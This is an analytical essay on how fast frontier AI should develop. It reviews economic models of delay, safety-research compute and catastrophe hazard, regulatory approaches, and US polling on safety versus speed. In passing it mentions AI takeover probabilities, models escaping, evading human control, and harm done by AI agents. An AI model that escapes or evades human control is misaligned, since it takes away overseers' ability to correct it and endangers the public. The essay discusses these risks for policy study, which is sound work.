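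One per cent of American GDP is roughly $290 billion a year, while Anthropic and Accenture plan to spend at least $0.4 billion a year on embedded evaluation. If Jones's assumptions are roughly right, society is almost certainly spending too little on safety, and delay is one thing more money could pay for. But he had no data on how effective safety spending is, and he chose the range of values himself.

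### Learning by waiting and learning by using

Extra time can also let people find out whether a technology is harmful before they depend on it. The economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman built a model in which this knowledge arrives over time, regardless of how much anyone uses the technology. If adoption is hard to reverse, society should adopt the technology gradually, so that it can still hold back if the technology proves harmful.

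Joshua Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, calls this "lab learning" and thinks much of what matters about AI will not show up in a lab. A social media algorithm can look harmless in tests and still change how millions of people behave. In his model, people discover harm only by using the technology, and wider use makes discovery more likely.

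A small example shows why this can reverse the advice. Suppose AI brings a benefit of 1 in each of two periods, and there is a 35% chance that it also does damage of 3. Its expected value in one period is

1 − 0.35 × 3 = −0.05

so a society that could learn nothing would leave it alone. But if everyone uses it in the first period, any harm comes to light, and people can abandon it if it is harmful. They then have a 65% chance of gaining 1 in the second period. The total is −0.05 + 0.65 = 0.60, and full adoption at once is the best choice.

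If people can't abandon the technology, full adoption has an expected value of −0.10, because a harmful AI keeps doing damage. The best choice is a limited trial at just under half of full scale. In general, Gans finds that irreversibility makes optimists more cautious, while some pessimists should still try the technology to learn about it.

Gans was writing mostly about lost jobs, misinformation and cyberattacks. Society can reverse some of those harms, at some expense. It could not reverse the loss of control over a superintelligent system, so in that case his argument for speed fails by his own reasoning. His argument also concerns adoption, whereas pacing rules restrict the building of stronger models. A government can encourage everyone to use current AI and learn from the results while it slows the development of stronger models. The AI Futures Project's proposed minimum share of computing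 power for customers would do roughly that.

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) combines both kinds of learning in one model. A company decides how far to scale up a technology in each period and can't undo what it has done. It knows at least as much as the regulator, and it gains more from success or suffers less from failure than society does. In the model, the best protection against the worst case is an adaptive speed limit, which caps how far the company can go in each period and takes account of new evidence as it arrives.

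The regulator sets the cap at the speed it would choose if it ran the company. A company that goes slower than this has usually learned something worrying, or expects to, so its caution also benefits society. Koh and Sanguanmoo also prove that, among rules with the best worst-case guarantee, this cap is the only one the regulator would never have reason to abandon later. Their result still holds if slower scaling also gives people time to reduce the harm.

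The theorem supports rules that someone can adjust. Amodei's waiting period, which an agency could lengthen, is closer to this than a percentage fixed in a statute. But the theorem doesn't determine how fast development should go. A regulator who thinks the danger is tiny and one who thinks it is enormous would both set an adaptive limit, and the first regulator's limit might never slow anyone down.

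### Danger per month and danger per advance

Delay can also make people less safe. A capable model is dangerous for as long as it exists, because it might escape or someone might misuse it. Economists call this state hazard. They call the danger of training a stronger model step hazard, which arises because nobody yet knows how the new model will behave. Slowing down adds months of state hazard without reducing step hazard, since the company still trains each stronger model.

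Hazards add up in a way that probabilities don't. If *H* is the total hazard over a period, the probability of a catastrophe during it is

*P* = 1 − e^(−*H*)

Suppose existing models carry a hazard of 0.02 a month, and advancing to a higher capability adds 0.30, however long it takes. If the advance takes 18 months, the cumulative hazard *H* is 0.66 and the probability of catastrophe is 48%. If it takes 30 months, *H* is 0.90 and the probability is 59%.

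Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner argue in their work on growth and existential risk that faster progress can lower the total risk when staying at the current level of technology isn't safe, because humanity spends less time at the dangerous stages. This is a serious objection to slowing down for its own sake. Supporters of delay have to answer that people will use the extra months to make AI safer, and whether the delay is worthwhile then depends on how much safer.

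Li Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, builds that answer into a model of one frontier company. At full speed, the company devotes 45% of its computing power to customers, 50% to capability research and 5% to safety research. Its total computing power doubles every six months. The model covers the period from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that dominates top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. At full speed, this period lasts 18 months.

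The hazard in any month is

(*state hazard* + *step hazard* × *speed of advance*) × e^(−*S*)

where *S* is the stock of safety knowledge. Research adds to this stock, and knowledge gained on today's models also protects people from later ones. Each addition of 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2) halves both kinds of hazard.

Gan uses the AI Futures Project's estimate of a 75% chance of an AI takeover if nobody slows down. That leaves a 25% chance of survival, so e^(−*H*) = 0.25 and the total hazard *H* is ln 4, or about 1.386. Halving the hazard once lowers the probability of takeover to 50%, halving it twice to 29%, and halving it three times to 16%. The last three months of the 18, when the most capable models arrive, account for three-quarters of the hazard.

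### Whether a ceiling and a deadline can both hold

Supporters of pacing promise that the danger will stay below some monthly ceiling and that the delay will not let a rival catch up. Gan asks when a regulator can keep both promises. He sets the ceiling at a hazard of 0.049 a month, or about 1.6% for each of three companies. He allows any level of capability to arrive up to 12 months late, so the company has 18 + 12 = 30 months in all.

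Without any safety knowledge, the final model would have a state hazard of 2.82 a month, which is 57 times the ceiling. Since 2^5.8 is about 57, safety research has to halve the hazard about 5.8 times. At the usual 5% share of computing power, one halving takes about eight months. Putting all the computing power into safety, 20 times as much, speeds learning up only 2.74 times, because Gan assumes that half of the usual learning needs no dedicated computing power and that the rest has diminishing returns. One halving then takes 2.9 months, and the whole task takes

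5.8 × 2.9 ≈ 17 months

or 17.2 before rounding. That fits into 30 months with room to spare. But if safety research is less productive than Gan assumes, it takes longer, and the limit is

17.2 / 30 ≈ 0.57

If research is less than 0.57 times as productive as he assumes, no policy can fulfill both promises. Even 0.57 times may not be enough, because a company that spends everything on safety for 30 months never builds the final model.

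Gan does find a policy that works, which he calls learn-then-replay. For the first year, the company puts all its computing power into safety research. By the end of that year it has four times as many chips, so it can carry out its original research programme with 12.5% of them instead of 50%, and the rest stay on safety. Every advance comes exactly a year late, and both promises hold if safety research is at least 0.69 times as productive as assumed. At that level, the probability of catastrophe is 8%, compared with 75% at full speed. Customers lose 13% of the value of the services they would have received over five years.

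The 13% loss makes this policy sound easier than it is. Customers get nothing for 30 months, and the five-year loss is small only because services at the end of the period are worth so much more than those at the beginning. A company with no sales during those 30 months would also have to keep doubling its computing power every six months, a 32-fold increase, with outside funding. Gan assumes that computing power grows regardless of the rule, but investors might not fund that growth, and the fear of an AI winter applies fully to a policy like this.

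A milder version is more believable. If safety research is exactly as productive as Gan assumes, the company can learn for 7.5 months and then give 39% of its computing power to customers, 40% to safety research and 21% to capability research. The probability of catastrophe is again 8%. Customers lose 4.1% of their services over five years, but still lose about half in the first two years.

A company could stay under the ceiling every month and still be as dangerous overall as one with no ceiling. A monthly hazard of 0.049 for 30 months adds up to about 1.48, which gives a total risk of 1 − e^(−1.48), or 77%, slightly more than the risk at full speed. In these results, the risk falls to 8% because safety knowledge keeps the hazard far below the ceiling for most of the time.

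Gan also tests when a pause is most useful. In his main scenario, a 12-month pause at the beginning, with the freed computing power going to safety, lowers the risk from 75% to 15%, and no later start does better. Bostrom expected a later pause to work better, because researchers can learn more from stronger models. Gan's result moves towards Bostrom's view only when safety research becomes three times as productive over time and half of what researchers learned early no longer applies to later models. The best time to start is then the ninth month, but waiting until then lowers the risk only slightly, to 27% instead of the 30% from starting immediately. This supports slowing down early better than Amodei's remark about bacteria, which left open why the slowdown should come now, but it depends on early safety work staying useful for much stronger models.

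### Who pays for the safety work

Extra computing power for safety has to come from customers or from capability research. Only taking it from research slows the frontier and so gives rivals time. A companion paper, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026), compares the two options under a fixed limit on what customers may lose. The limit is 11.5% of the services they would receive during the 18 months, or about two months' worth.

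If customers pay at a constant rate, safety research's share of the company's computing power rises from 5% to 14.8%, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 58%. Spending more early lowers the probability to 51%. With this approach, the share starts above a third and returns to 5% by the halfway point in capability. Customers lose less when the company diverts chips to safety research early, because it has fewer chips and weaker models then, and the knowledge gained reduces nearly all the later risk. If the probability of catastrophe starts at 25%, the same approach lowers it to 14%.

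This policy lowers the estimated chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51% without delaying any model. For the argument about oversight, that is the most interesting result in either paper, because it suggests that much of the safety could come from slower or scarcer service. A 51% chance of catastrophe is still appalling, and anyone who believed the 75% estimate would want to reduce the risk further. But someone worried about China could accept this policy and reject a computing cap.

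Taking computing power from capability research becomes better than taking it from customers when research already uses a very large share of the company's total, because losing a little then causes hardly any delay. In Gan's baseline, the change comes when research takes 64%. Anthropic's accounts show that at most 27% of its spending on computing power in the first half of 2026 went to serving paying customers, leaving at least 73% for everything else. Those figures favor taking it from research, but the 73% includes free users and the company's own everyday use of its models, so the true research share could be under 64%. OpenAI spent about half of its computing budget on research and development in 2025, which would favor taking it from customers.

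The answer also depends on how customers value the service. Safety work should take its resources from customer service if each further cut hurts customers only slightly more than the last, and from capability research if each cut hurts them much more. Gan's assumption about this is a convention, and he shows that other reasonable assumptions reverse the result.

Someone would also have to check that the computing power went to safety. Gan assumes that a regulator can see how the company uses it, although safety work is often hard to distinguish from capability work. An evaluator embedded in the company could at least examine how the computing power is used.

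### If safety research achieves little

Nobody has measured how much a month of safety research lowers the danger. Gan estimates that a month at the usual share removes 8.3% of all later hazard. He derives this from another guess by the AI Futures Project, that requiring safety cases would lower the chance of a takeover from 75% to about 40%, and he treats that drop as the effect of a 12-month pause. Twelve months at 8.3% leave 0.356 of the original hazard, so it falls from 1.386 to 0.493. The wait itself adds 0.018, for a total of 0.511, which gives a takeover chance of 1 − e^(−0.511), or 40%.

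The calculation is sound, but the model's figure for the productivity of safety research comes from people who already favour a slowdown. Someone who thinks alignment research has achieved very little, or that the problem is too hard for a year or two of work to make much difference, could enter a lower number and get a much worse result, though that number would also be a guess.

At the extreme, where safety research achieves nothing, some pacing rules do harm. Gan sets each rule so that it uses a year of the lead over a rival:

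- Minimum shares for customers and safety research, which stretch the 18 months to 30, raise the probability of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points.
- A rule that makes researchers use older models raises it by 16.8 points, because it causes most of its delay near the end, when the models already in existence are at their most dangerous.
- A 12-month pause at the start lowers it by 4.7 points, even though nobody learns anything. Chips accumulate during the pause, and the company then passes through the dangerous levels faster.

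The last result assumes that a sudden burst of progress is no more dangerous than the same progress spread over a longer time. Many people who worry about AI believe a burst is more dangerous, and fear that a pause would end in one. A pause that begins after about the thirteenth month raises the risk even under Gan's assumption.

A regulator who doesn't know how productive safety research will be can choose whether disappointing research leads to more risk or more delay. Fixing the shares of computing power sets the dates, so the public bears more risk than the regulator expected if the research disappoints. Under a ceiling on risk, the delay grows instead. Gan set his ceiling to use up a year of the lead. If safety research is half as productive as he assumes, the same ceiling requires a delay of 25 months, and if it is a quarter as productive, 52 months. The AI Futures Project thinks China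 would need about 12 months to catch up.

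## How policy analysts and pollsters frame the choice

Nobody has measured how much a month of delay improves safety, so the public argument depends largely on how people describe the choice. An analyst who asks what a rule would stop people from inventing can reach the opposite conclusion from one who asks what a company should have to prove before it builds something dangerous, even if they agree on every figure.

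What counts as "slow" depends on how fast one expects AI to advance. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Mowshowitz, posting as thezvi, notes that opponents of the July letter say they want AI to go fast, but the progress they have in mind is "not all that fast", though extremely fast by historical standards. Someone who expects AI to automate its own research within a year or two could support slowing it a great deal and still expect more progress than these opponents predict without any rules.

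People also disagree about who bears the burden of proof. A post on the economics blog Noahpinion identifies three claims implicit in the letter: that companies are close to fully automating AI research, that this would bring serious risks, and that being able to slow down is a good way to address them. The post warns that slowing AI "should not be taken lightly", which leaves supporters to establish all three claims. The Statement on Superintelligence instead puts the burden on developers.

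### Opportunity cost

Libertarian critics of state and local AI laws usually start from opportunity cost. In the short run, governments and companies spend money on a rule and give up output. The long-run loss is harder to see because it is products that nobody ever builds. These critics hold that people should be free to experiment by default, so a lawmaker has to show that existing law can't handle a problem before adding to it. They count the losses of inventors and future customers most carefully.

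Going fast has an opportunity cost, just as slowing down does. A company that releases a model today gives up the safer version it could have released two months later. Jones also estimates how much to spend on AI safety by comparing what people give up either way.

The argument fits some rules better than others. A state law on how employers may use AI affects thousands of businesses, any of which might have found a valuable new use for it. A cap on research computing affects only a handful of developers, and everyone else can still experiment with existing models. The loss from a cap depends on how much of AI's value comes from new frontier models rather than from better use of older ones.

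The strength of the opportunity-cost objection to pacing depends on how much businesses would gain if they had to use the same models for a year, but could still adapt them to particular jobs and build better software around them. The objection would be weak if they got most of the gains they had expected from newer models, and strong if the gains stopped within weeks. OpenAI's two pauses were far too short to tell which would happen.

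### Regulating use or regulating development

Other analysts think governments should regulate AI lightly because stricter rules wouldn't work. Koonin (2026), in *Regulating AI Development*, a paper for the Hoover Institution at Stanford University, argues that calls to "regulate AI" mix up two different jobs. Governments can regulate how people use AI within their borders, for example in hiring or medical diagnosis, and many already do. Regulating the development of more capable models is much harder, because research continues in many countries and none of them controls the rest. Koonin describes three obstacles:

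- **Verification.** Inspectors can look for enrichment plants and radioactive material, but training an AI model leaves no comparable trace. Biological weapons fall in between, since companies that make DNA to order can screen for dangerous sequences.
- **Self-interest.** Countries tend to abandon agreements once keeping them becomes expensive, as many did with climate treaties. AI offers military power as well as money, so the temptation would be greater.
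- **Benefits.** Most countries gave up little of everyday value when they renounced nuclear weapons. Limits on AI would meet opposition from oncologists, farmers, teachers and eventually patients.

Koonin assumes that the United States can't stop the AI race, so he argues that regulators must show a rule is enforceable before imposing it. He gives particular weight to what a country loses by keeping its promises while its rivals cheat. Abiri rejects a version of this reasoning, calling it "Regulation Sacrifice".

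Most of Koonin's case counts against the strong version of the argument for oversight, which requires a real delay. He doubts that safety tests before release would be effective, because models have so many uses and risks and change so quickly. But he accepts that domestic oversight can make companies more transparent and accountable, which is most of what the weak version requires.

Koonin's point about verification is less convincing for the largest models. He writes that, from the outside, training a 70-billion-parameter model on rented computers looks just like weather forecasting. That may be true, but frontier training takes far more computing power, and if anyone could easily get that much, export controls would achieve nothing. Reliable monitoring of large data centres would therefore be strong evidence against him. A continued fall in the cost of training would support him, because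 developers could then build dangerous models with too few chips for anyone to notice.

Britain followed a light-handed approach for years. Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman (2025), in *From Turing to Tomorrow*, recount how Boris Johnson's government took over an "agile" approach to technology and renamed it "pro-innovation". In 2022 the government told existing regulators to concentrate on "high-risk concerns rather than hypothetical or low risks". Regulators who followed this guidance had little reason to examine frontier models, because a catastrophe that has never happened counts as hypothetical.

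After ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, Britain founded an AI Safety Institute but still did not regulate frontier development. Ritchie and colleagues recommend a flexible regulator for the most advanced systems. They describe the government as having "competing objectives", growth and the control of risk, and so accept a trade-off that the label "pro-innovation" tends to hide.

A precautionary regulator makes the developer prove safety before release, as American drug law does. Peltzman's estimate of the drugs lost after 1962 is evidence against that approach. A long series of increasingly capable models that caused no serious harm would also be evidence against it, though serious harm caused by OpenAI's agents interrupted any such series in July.

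### Preparing to regulate

Both approaches assume that a government has to choose now between restraint and control. Winter and Bullock, in *Radical Optionality*, think it can put off the choice. They want governments to avoid overregulating in the short term while building the institutions, legal powers and sources of information needed to regulate well later. They assume that AI could transform society as much as the Industrial Revolution did, possibly within about ten years. They also expect its benefits to outweigh its risks, and think capable institutions take so long to build that a government that waits for certainty will start too late.

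On this view, there is no real trade-off in the near term. Companies would bear "only negligible burdens", and taxpayers would bear the main costs. Optimists and pessimists could support the same preparations without agreeing on how dangerous AI is. The table lists the six measures and the delay each would probably cause.

| Measure | Probable delay |
|---|---|
| Reporting and transparency requirements | Almost none, since staff can write reports while research continues |
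| Protection for whistleblowers | None, unless somebody acts on what they reveal |
| Sharing information with allied governments | None |
| Legal definitions that officials can update quickly | None directly, though frequent changes could make companies hesitate |
| Capacity for voluntary and mandatory tests before release | Little while tests are voluntary, but possibly weeks or months if a model must pass |
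| Voluntary security standards for model weights | Possibly some, if a company postpones training until it meets them |

The claim that the burdens are negligible is right for the first three measures but doubtful for the last two, security work and mandatory testing. Even security work may do little to slow frontier AI if Lifland is right that Anthropic's postponed training run delayed dangerous capabilities by only days. That would leave mandatory testing as the only exception.

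Winter and Bullock also write that virtually anything that even slightly improves the chance of a good outcome is worth its downsides. That would justify a delay that improved the odds, even if it burdened companies. To reject a delay, they have to argue that it would not help, or that governments don't yet know enough to impose it sensibly.

Their proposal postpones the trade-off until a government uses its new powers. Leicht expects governments to try to pace AI soon, as incidents continue or as policymakers hear more about self-improvement, and to choose a flawed method if nobody has designed a better one. This is a good reason to prepare, but it suggests that the period without a trade-off will be rather short. The case for preparation would be weaker if the new agencies took many researchers away from their work, or if they started regulating immediately, whether or not the evidence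 called for it.

### Slower now, faster later

*The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing* (Rao, 2026) addresses people who want technology to advance quickly. Its subtitle, "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI", adapts a military saying that people who hurry make mistakes and lose time. Rao first published the essay on September 13, the day after Amodei's, so accelerationists had an argument for pacing from the start.

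Thornhill described the most plausible way for this to work, in which a modest slowdown prevents a disaster and the harsh limits that would follow it. The delay *d* would then be positive this year and negative later. Late cures and lost growth still count as losses, but they become reasons to slow down. Opponents of pacing have to show that development would go smoothly without it.

Some companies may have a more selfish reason to want slower development. Thompson (2026) argues in *Frontier Overhangs* that pacing may be sincere but would also be strategically useful to the leading laboratories, because it would give them time to reduce the overhangs that advances in their models have caused. An overhang usually means an ability that exists but that people do not yet use. If Thompson is right, slower development could strengthen the companies that are now ahead, and outsiders would struggle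 to tell caution from business strategy.

Leicht compares pacing AI to "flattening the curve" during the Covid-19 pandemic. Slowing infections kept hospitals from having too many patients at once, and slowing AI might similarly keep institutions from facing too many changes at once. Because a flatter curve reaches every level later, the comparison supports pacing as a way to cope with change, but not as a way to get AI sooner in the end.

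People can observe whether accidents slow AI down. OpenAI recovered quickly from its pauses, but the July hacking did little damage, so that recovery is weak evidence of how a disaster would affect development. If development recovered just as quickly from several larger incidents, there would be little reason to think that going slowly now saves time later.

### Polls that pose the trade-off

Analysts often say which losses the public would or wouldn't accept. Pollsters have asked, and large majorities of Americans choose caution.

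The best-known result comes from a nationally representative Gallup survey. Longterm Wiki's *Failed and Stalled AI Policy Proposals* dates the interviews to April 25 to May 5, 2025. Vigers and Lall's *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* reports that 80% of adults wanted the government to "maintain rules for AI safety and data security" even if this meant developing AI capabilities more slowly. Only 9% wanted it to put speed first, "even if it means reducing rules for AI safety and data security", and 11% were unsure. Support for maintaining the rules was 88% among Democrats and 79% among both Republicans and independents.

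The 2025 Axios Harris poll asked about companies instead of the government. Axios' *Americans to business* reports that 77% wanted companies to take their time with AI and "get it right the first time", even if breakthroughs came later. The other 23% wanted companies to develop AI quickly and speed up breakthroughs, even if that led to mistakes. These figures add up to 100%, so the poll apparently had no option for people who weren't sure. Support for going slowly was highest among baby boomers (91%) and lowest among millennials (63%), with Generation Z, the youngest group, at 74%.

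Both questions make caution the easier choice. Gallup's word "maintain" implies that adequate rules already exist and that the other side wants to remove them, but the United States had very few rules for frontier AI in the spring of 2025. The question also combines AI safety with data security, so someone worried only about stolen passwords would probably choose the same answer as someone who fears extinction. The Axios Harris poll links speed with mistakes and slowness with getting it right, although a company can move slowly and still make mistakes.

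Advocates have since read more into the Gallup result than the question supports. Public Citizen's *AI Polling Memo* (2026) cites it as evidence that voters of all parties demand a "crackdown" on large technology companies and AI. Wanting to keep rules is a much milder position, and Vigers and Lall note that the survey did not explore which rules people had in mind.

Asked who should test AI systems before release, 72% of the survey's respondents chose independent experts, 48% the government and 37% each company. (They could evidently choose more than one.) This suggests the public would be fairly comfortable with outside evaluators like METR, provided they really were independent.

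### When China enters the question

Neither question mentioned China, but raising the subject can reduce support for limits on AI. In a survey by America's New Majority Project, a conservative polling group, 66% of respondents at first preferred policies that limit rapid AI development in the United States, and 19% preferred policies that allow it. After respondents considered the threat of China becoming the world leader in AI, 50% still wanted limits and 33% wanted AI developed as quickly as possible.

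People who have just answered questions about the Chinese Communist Party may guess what the pollster is looking for, which could explain part of the change. But the survey reasonably resembles a political campaign, where opponents of pacing would bring up China constantly. It also shows a problem for an international agreement, since 74% did not trust the Party to comply with one.

Other polls mentioned China in the question from the start, and caution received more support in them. Balara (2025) reports a Fox News survey from December 2025 in which 8 in 10 registered voters favoured a careful approach to manage risks to the United States, while 2 in 10 preferred rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China. The question stated no disadvantage to the careful approach, so voters could choose it without accepting that China might take the lead.

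Swartz's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* reports that a majority of voters wanted stricter AI rules even if that potentially gave China the lead. The polling company Change Research surveyed 2,702 registered voters from April 3 to 7, 2026. More Republicans supported regulation than opposed it, though they were less keen than Democrats. In the company's March 2025 survey of 2,299 voters, a majority also preferred stricter rules even if they made American companies less competitive. Most people in that earlier survey also wanted to keep America's lead and slow China's progress, so they were choosing between two things they valued. Polling reported by TIME likewise found most voters sceptical of racing China without domestic regulation.

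Many Americans don't think the United States leads in AI. In Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), a survey of 3,488 adults from June 22 to 28, 36% said China was more advanced in AI, only 12% said the United States was, and a third weren't sure. People who think China is ahead may be unmoved by warnings that regulation could make the United States lose its lead, or the warnings may convince them that the country needs to hurry. The polls on the trade-off can't distinguish between these reactions.

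Pew's results can also look different depending on which answers a writer adds together. In its survey, 43% of adults said American leadership in AI was extremely or very important, and another 34% said it was somewhat important. An opponent of the race could report that fewer than half consider leadership very important, while a supporter could report that 77% consider it important. Gallup found that a similar share, 79%, thought it important to have more advanced AI than other countries.

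### How the alternative changes the answer

The alternative a policy is paired with can matter more than whether the question mentions China. The AI Policy Institute surveyed 1,007 likely voters on June 10 and 11 for *The AI Safety Majority* (2026). Voters had to choose one policy from each pair, and two kinds of ban each appeared twice, with a different alternative each time.

| Policy | Alternative | Chose the ban | Chose the alternative |
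|---|---|---|---|
| Ban AI more powerful than today's | No regulation | 63% | 17% |
| Ban AI more powerful than today's | Mandatory safety standards | 21% | 66% |
| Ban local data centres | Data centres with no AI rules | 57% | 21% |
| Ban local data centres | Data centres with AI safeguards | 38% | 47% |

Support for the ban on more powerful AI was 63% when the only alternative was no regulation, and 21% otherwise. A campaigner for a pause could accurately cite the first figure and an opponent the second, although both come from the same voters.

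The proposed AI ban would have lasted until research proved the more powerful systems safe, so it amounts to a conditional pause. Voters' strong preference for standards suggests that most of them want something like the weak version of the argument, in which oversight comes first and any delay is a by-product. But they might not have realised how much delay the standards could involve. The standards required companies to prevent their most advanced models from evading human control. Westover doubts that anyone can yet certify this, and if no company can meet the standards, they also amount to a pause.

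The survey contains another sign of this confusion. When the institute asked about a single statement, 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control. Taken literally, that would stop some frontier development for an unknown period. Many who rejected a conditional ban in favour of standards must also have agreed with this statement. They had no alternative to compare it with, and people tend to agree with statements that sound reasonable.

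Across eight wordings of a question about federal oversight, support ranged from 59% to 78%. The AI Policy Institute acknowledges that the size of the majority depends on the question. Its respondents came from opt-in online panels, so the exact percentages are less reliable than those from a random sample. The 42-point difference between the two results for the AI ban is too large for the sampling method to explain, since the same sample answered both questions.

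### What a majority for slower AI can establish

None of these polls told people how long the delay would be or what they would lose by it, so respondents had to decide for themselves what "more slowly" meant and may have imagined very different things.

Gallup found that 80% of people favour safety rules even if AI develops more slowly, but a legislator can't infer from that figure whether voters would prefer a 14-day waiting period or a cap that delays development by a year. Suppose 30% of people would accept a delay of up to a month, 30% up to a year, 20% up to ten years, and 20% none. Then 80% would favour safety rules, but only 50% would support a one-year delay and only 20% a ten-year delay. These invented figures are one of many sets that fit Gallup's result.

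A more useful question would state both sides of a specific trade-off. It might ask whether people would accept new medical treatments arriving four months later if this lowered the chance of a catastrophe from 10% to 9%. Researchers could vary the length of the delay and the size of the reduction to find where support falls sharply. The loss would still be hypothetical, and someone waiting for a cancer drug could answer very differently from someone in good health.

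Polls that leave out the trade-off show unease about AI, but not a willingness to give anything up. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) found that 64% of adults thought so, while 8% thought AI was developing too slowly. It surveyed 2,140 adults from September 24 to 28, shortly after Trump rejected a slowdown. Even among Republicans, 54% thought AI was moving too fast. In an Annenberg Public Policy Center survey of 1,330 adult citizens in February and March, 65% said the government had done too little to regulate AI.

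The AP-NORC survey also asked what the government should prioritise. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about 8 in 10 people thought it extremely or very important to keep AI under human control. About half felt that way about promoting innovation, and slightly fewer about competing with China. Trump's main reason for refusing a slowdown therefore ranks fairly low among the public's priorities.

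These results are some evidence against Koonin's view that Americans object mostly to how companies use AI, not to the country's place at the frontier. But people who say AI is "developing too fast" may have either or both objections in mind. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver whom Ortutay and Sanders interviewed, worries most that self-driving trucks will take his job, and a waiting period for frontier research would not necessarily keep those trucks off the road.

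Koonin's other prediction, that people would not put up with restraint for long once they saw what they were missing, remains untested. It gets some support from a September poll of 1,502 registered voters, described in *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026). Half said AI was moving too fast, yet AI came last on a list of 13 issues they cared about. The poll was for a new organisation launched by Alex Bores, a former congressional candidate whom the AI industry had opposed. Voters who care that little about AI might not defend a pacing rule against patients or businesses who said it was hurting them.

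The 2025 results may already be out of date because opinion is still changing. Gallup (2026) found that 47% of adults under 30 believe AI does more harm than good, up from 36% a year earlier. Young people also stand to gain the most years from better medicine and to lose the most in a catastrophe.

The polls show that few Americans want speed for its own sake. The fast option got 9% in the Gallup survey, about 20% in the Fox News survey and 23% in the Axios Harris survey. Even after people had considered the Chinese threat, it reached only 33%. Politicians who claim the public is demanding faster AI are wrong. But these surveys covered only the United States, and people elsewhere would also wait longer for new treatments if AI slowed down, and would also die if an American company lost control of its AI.
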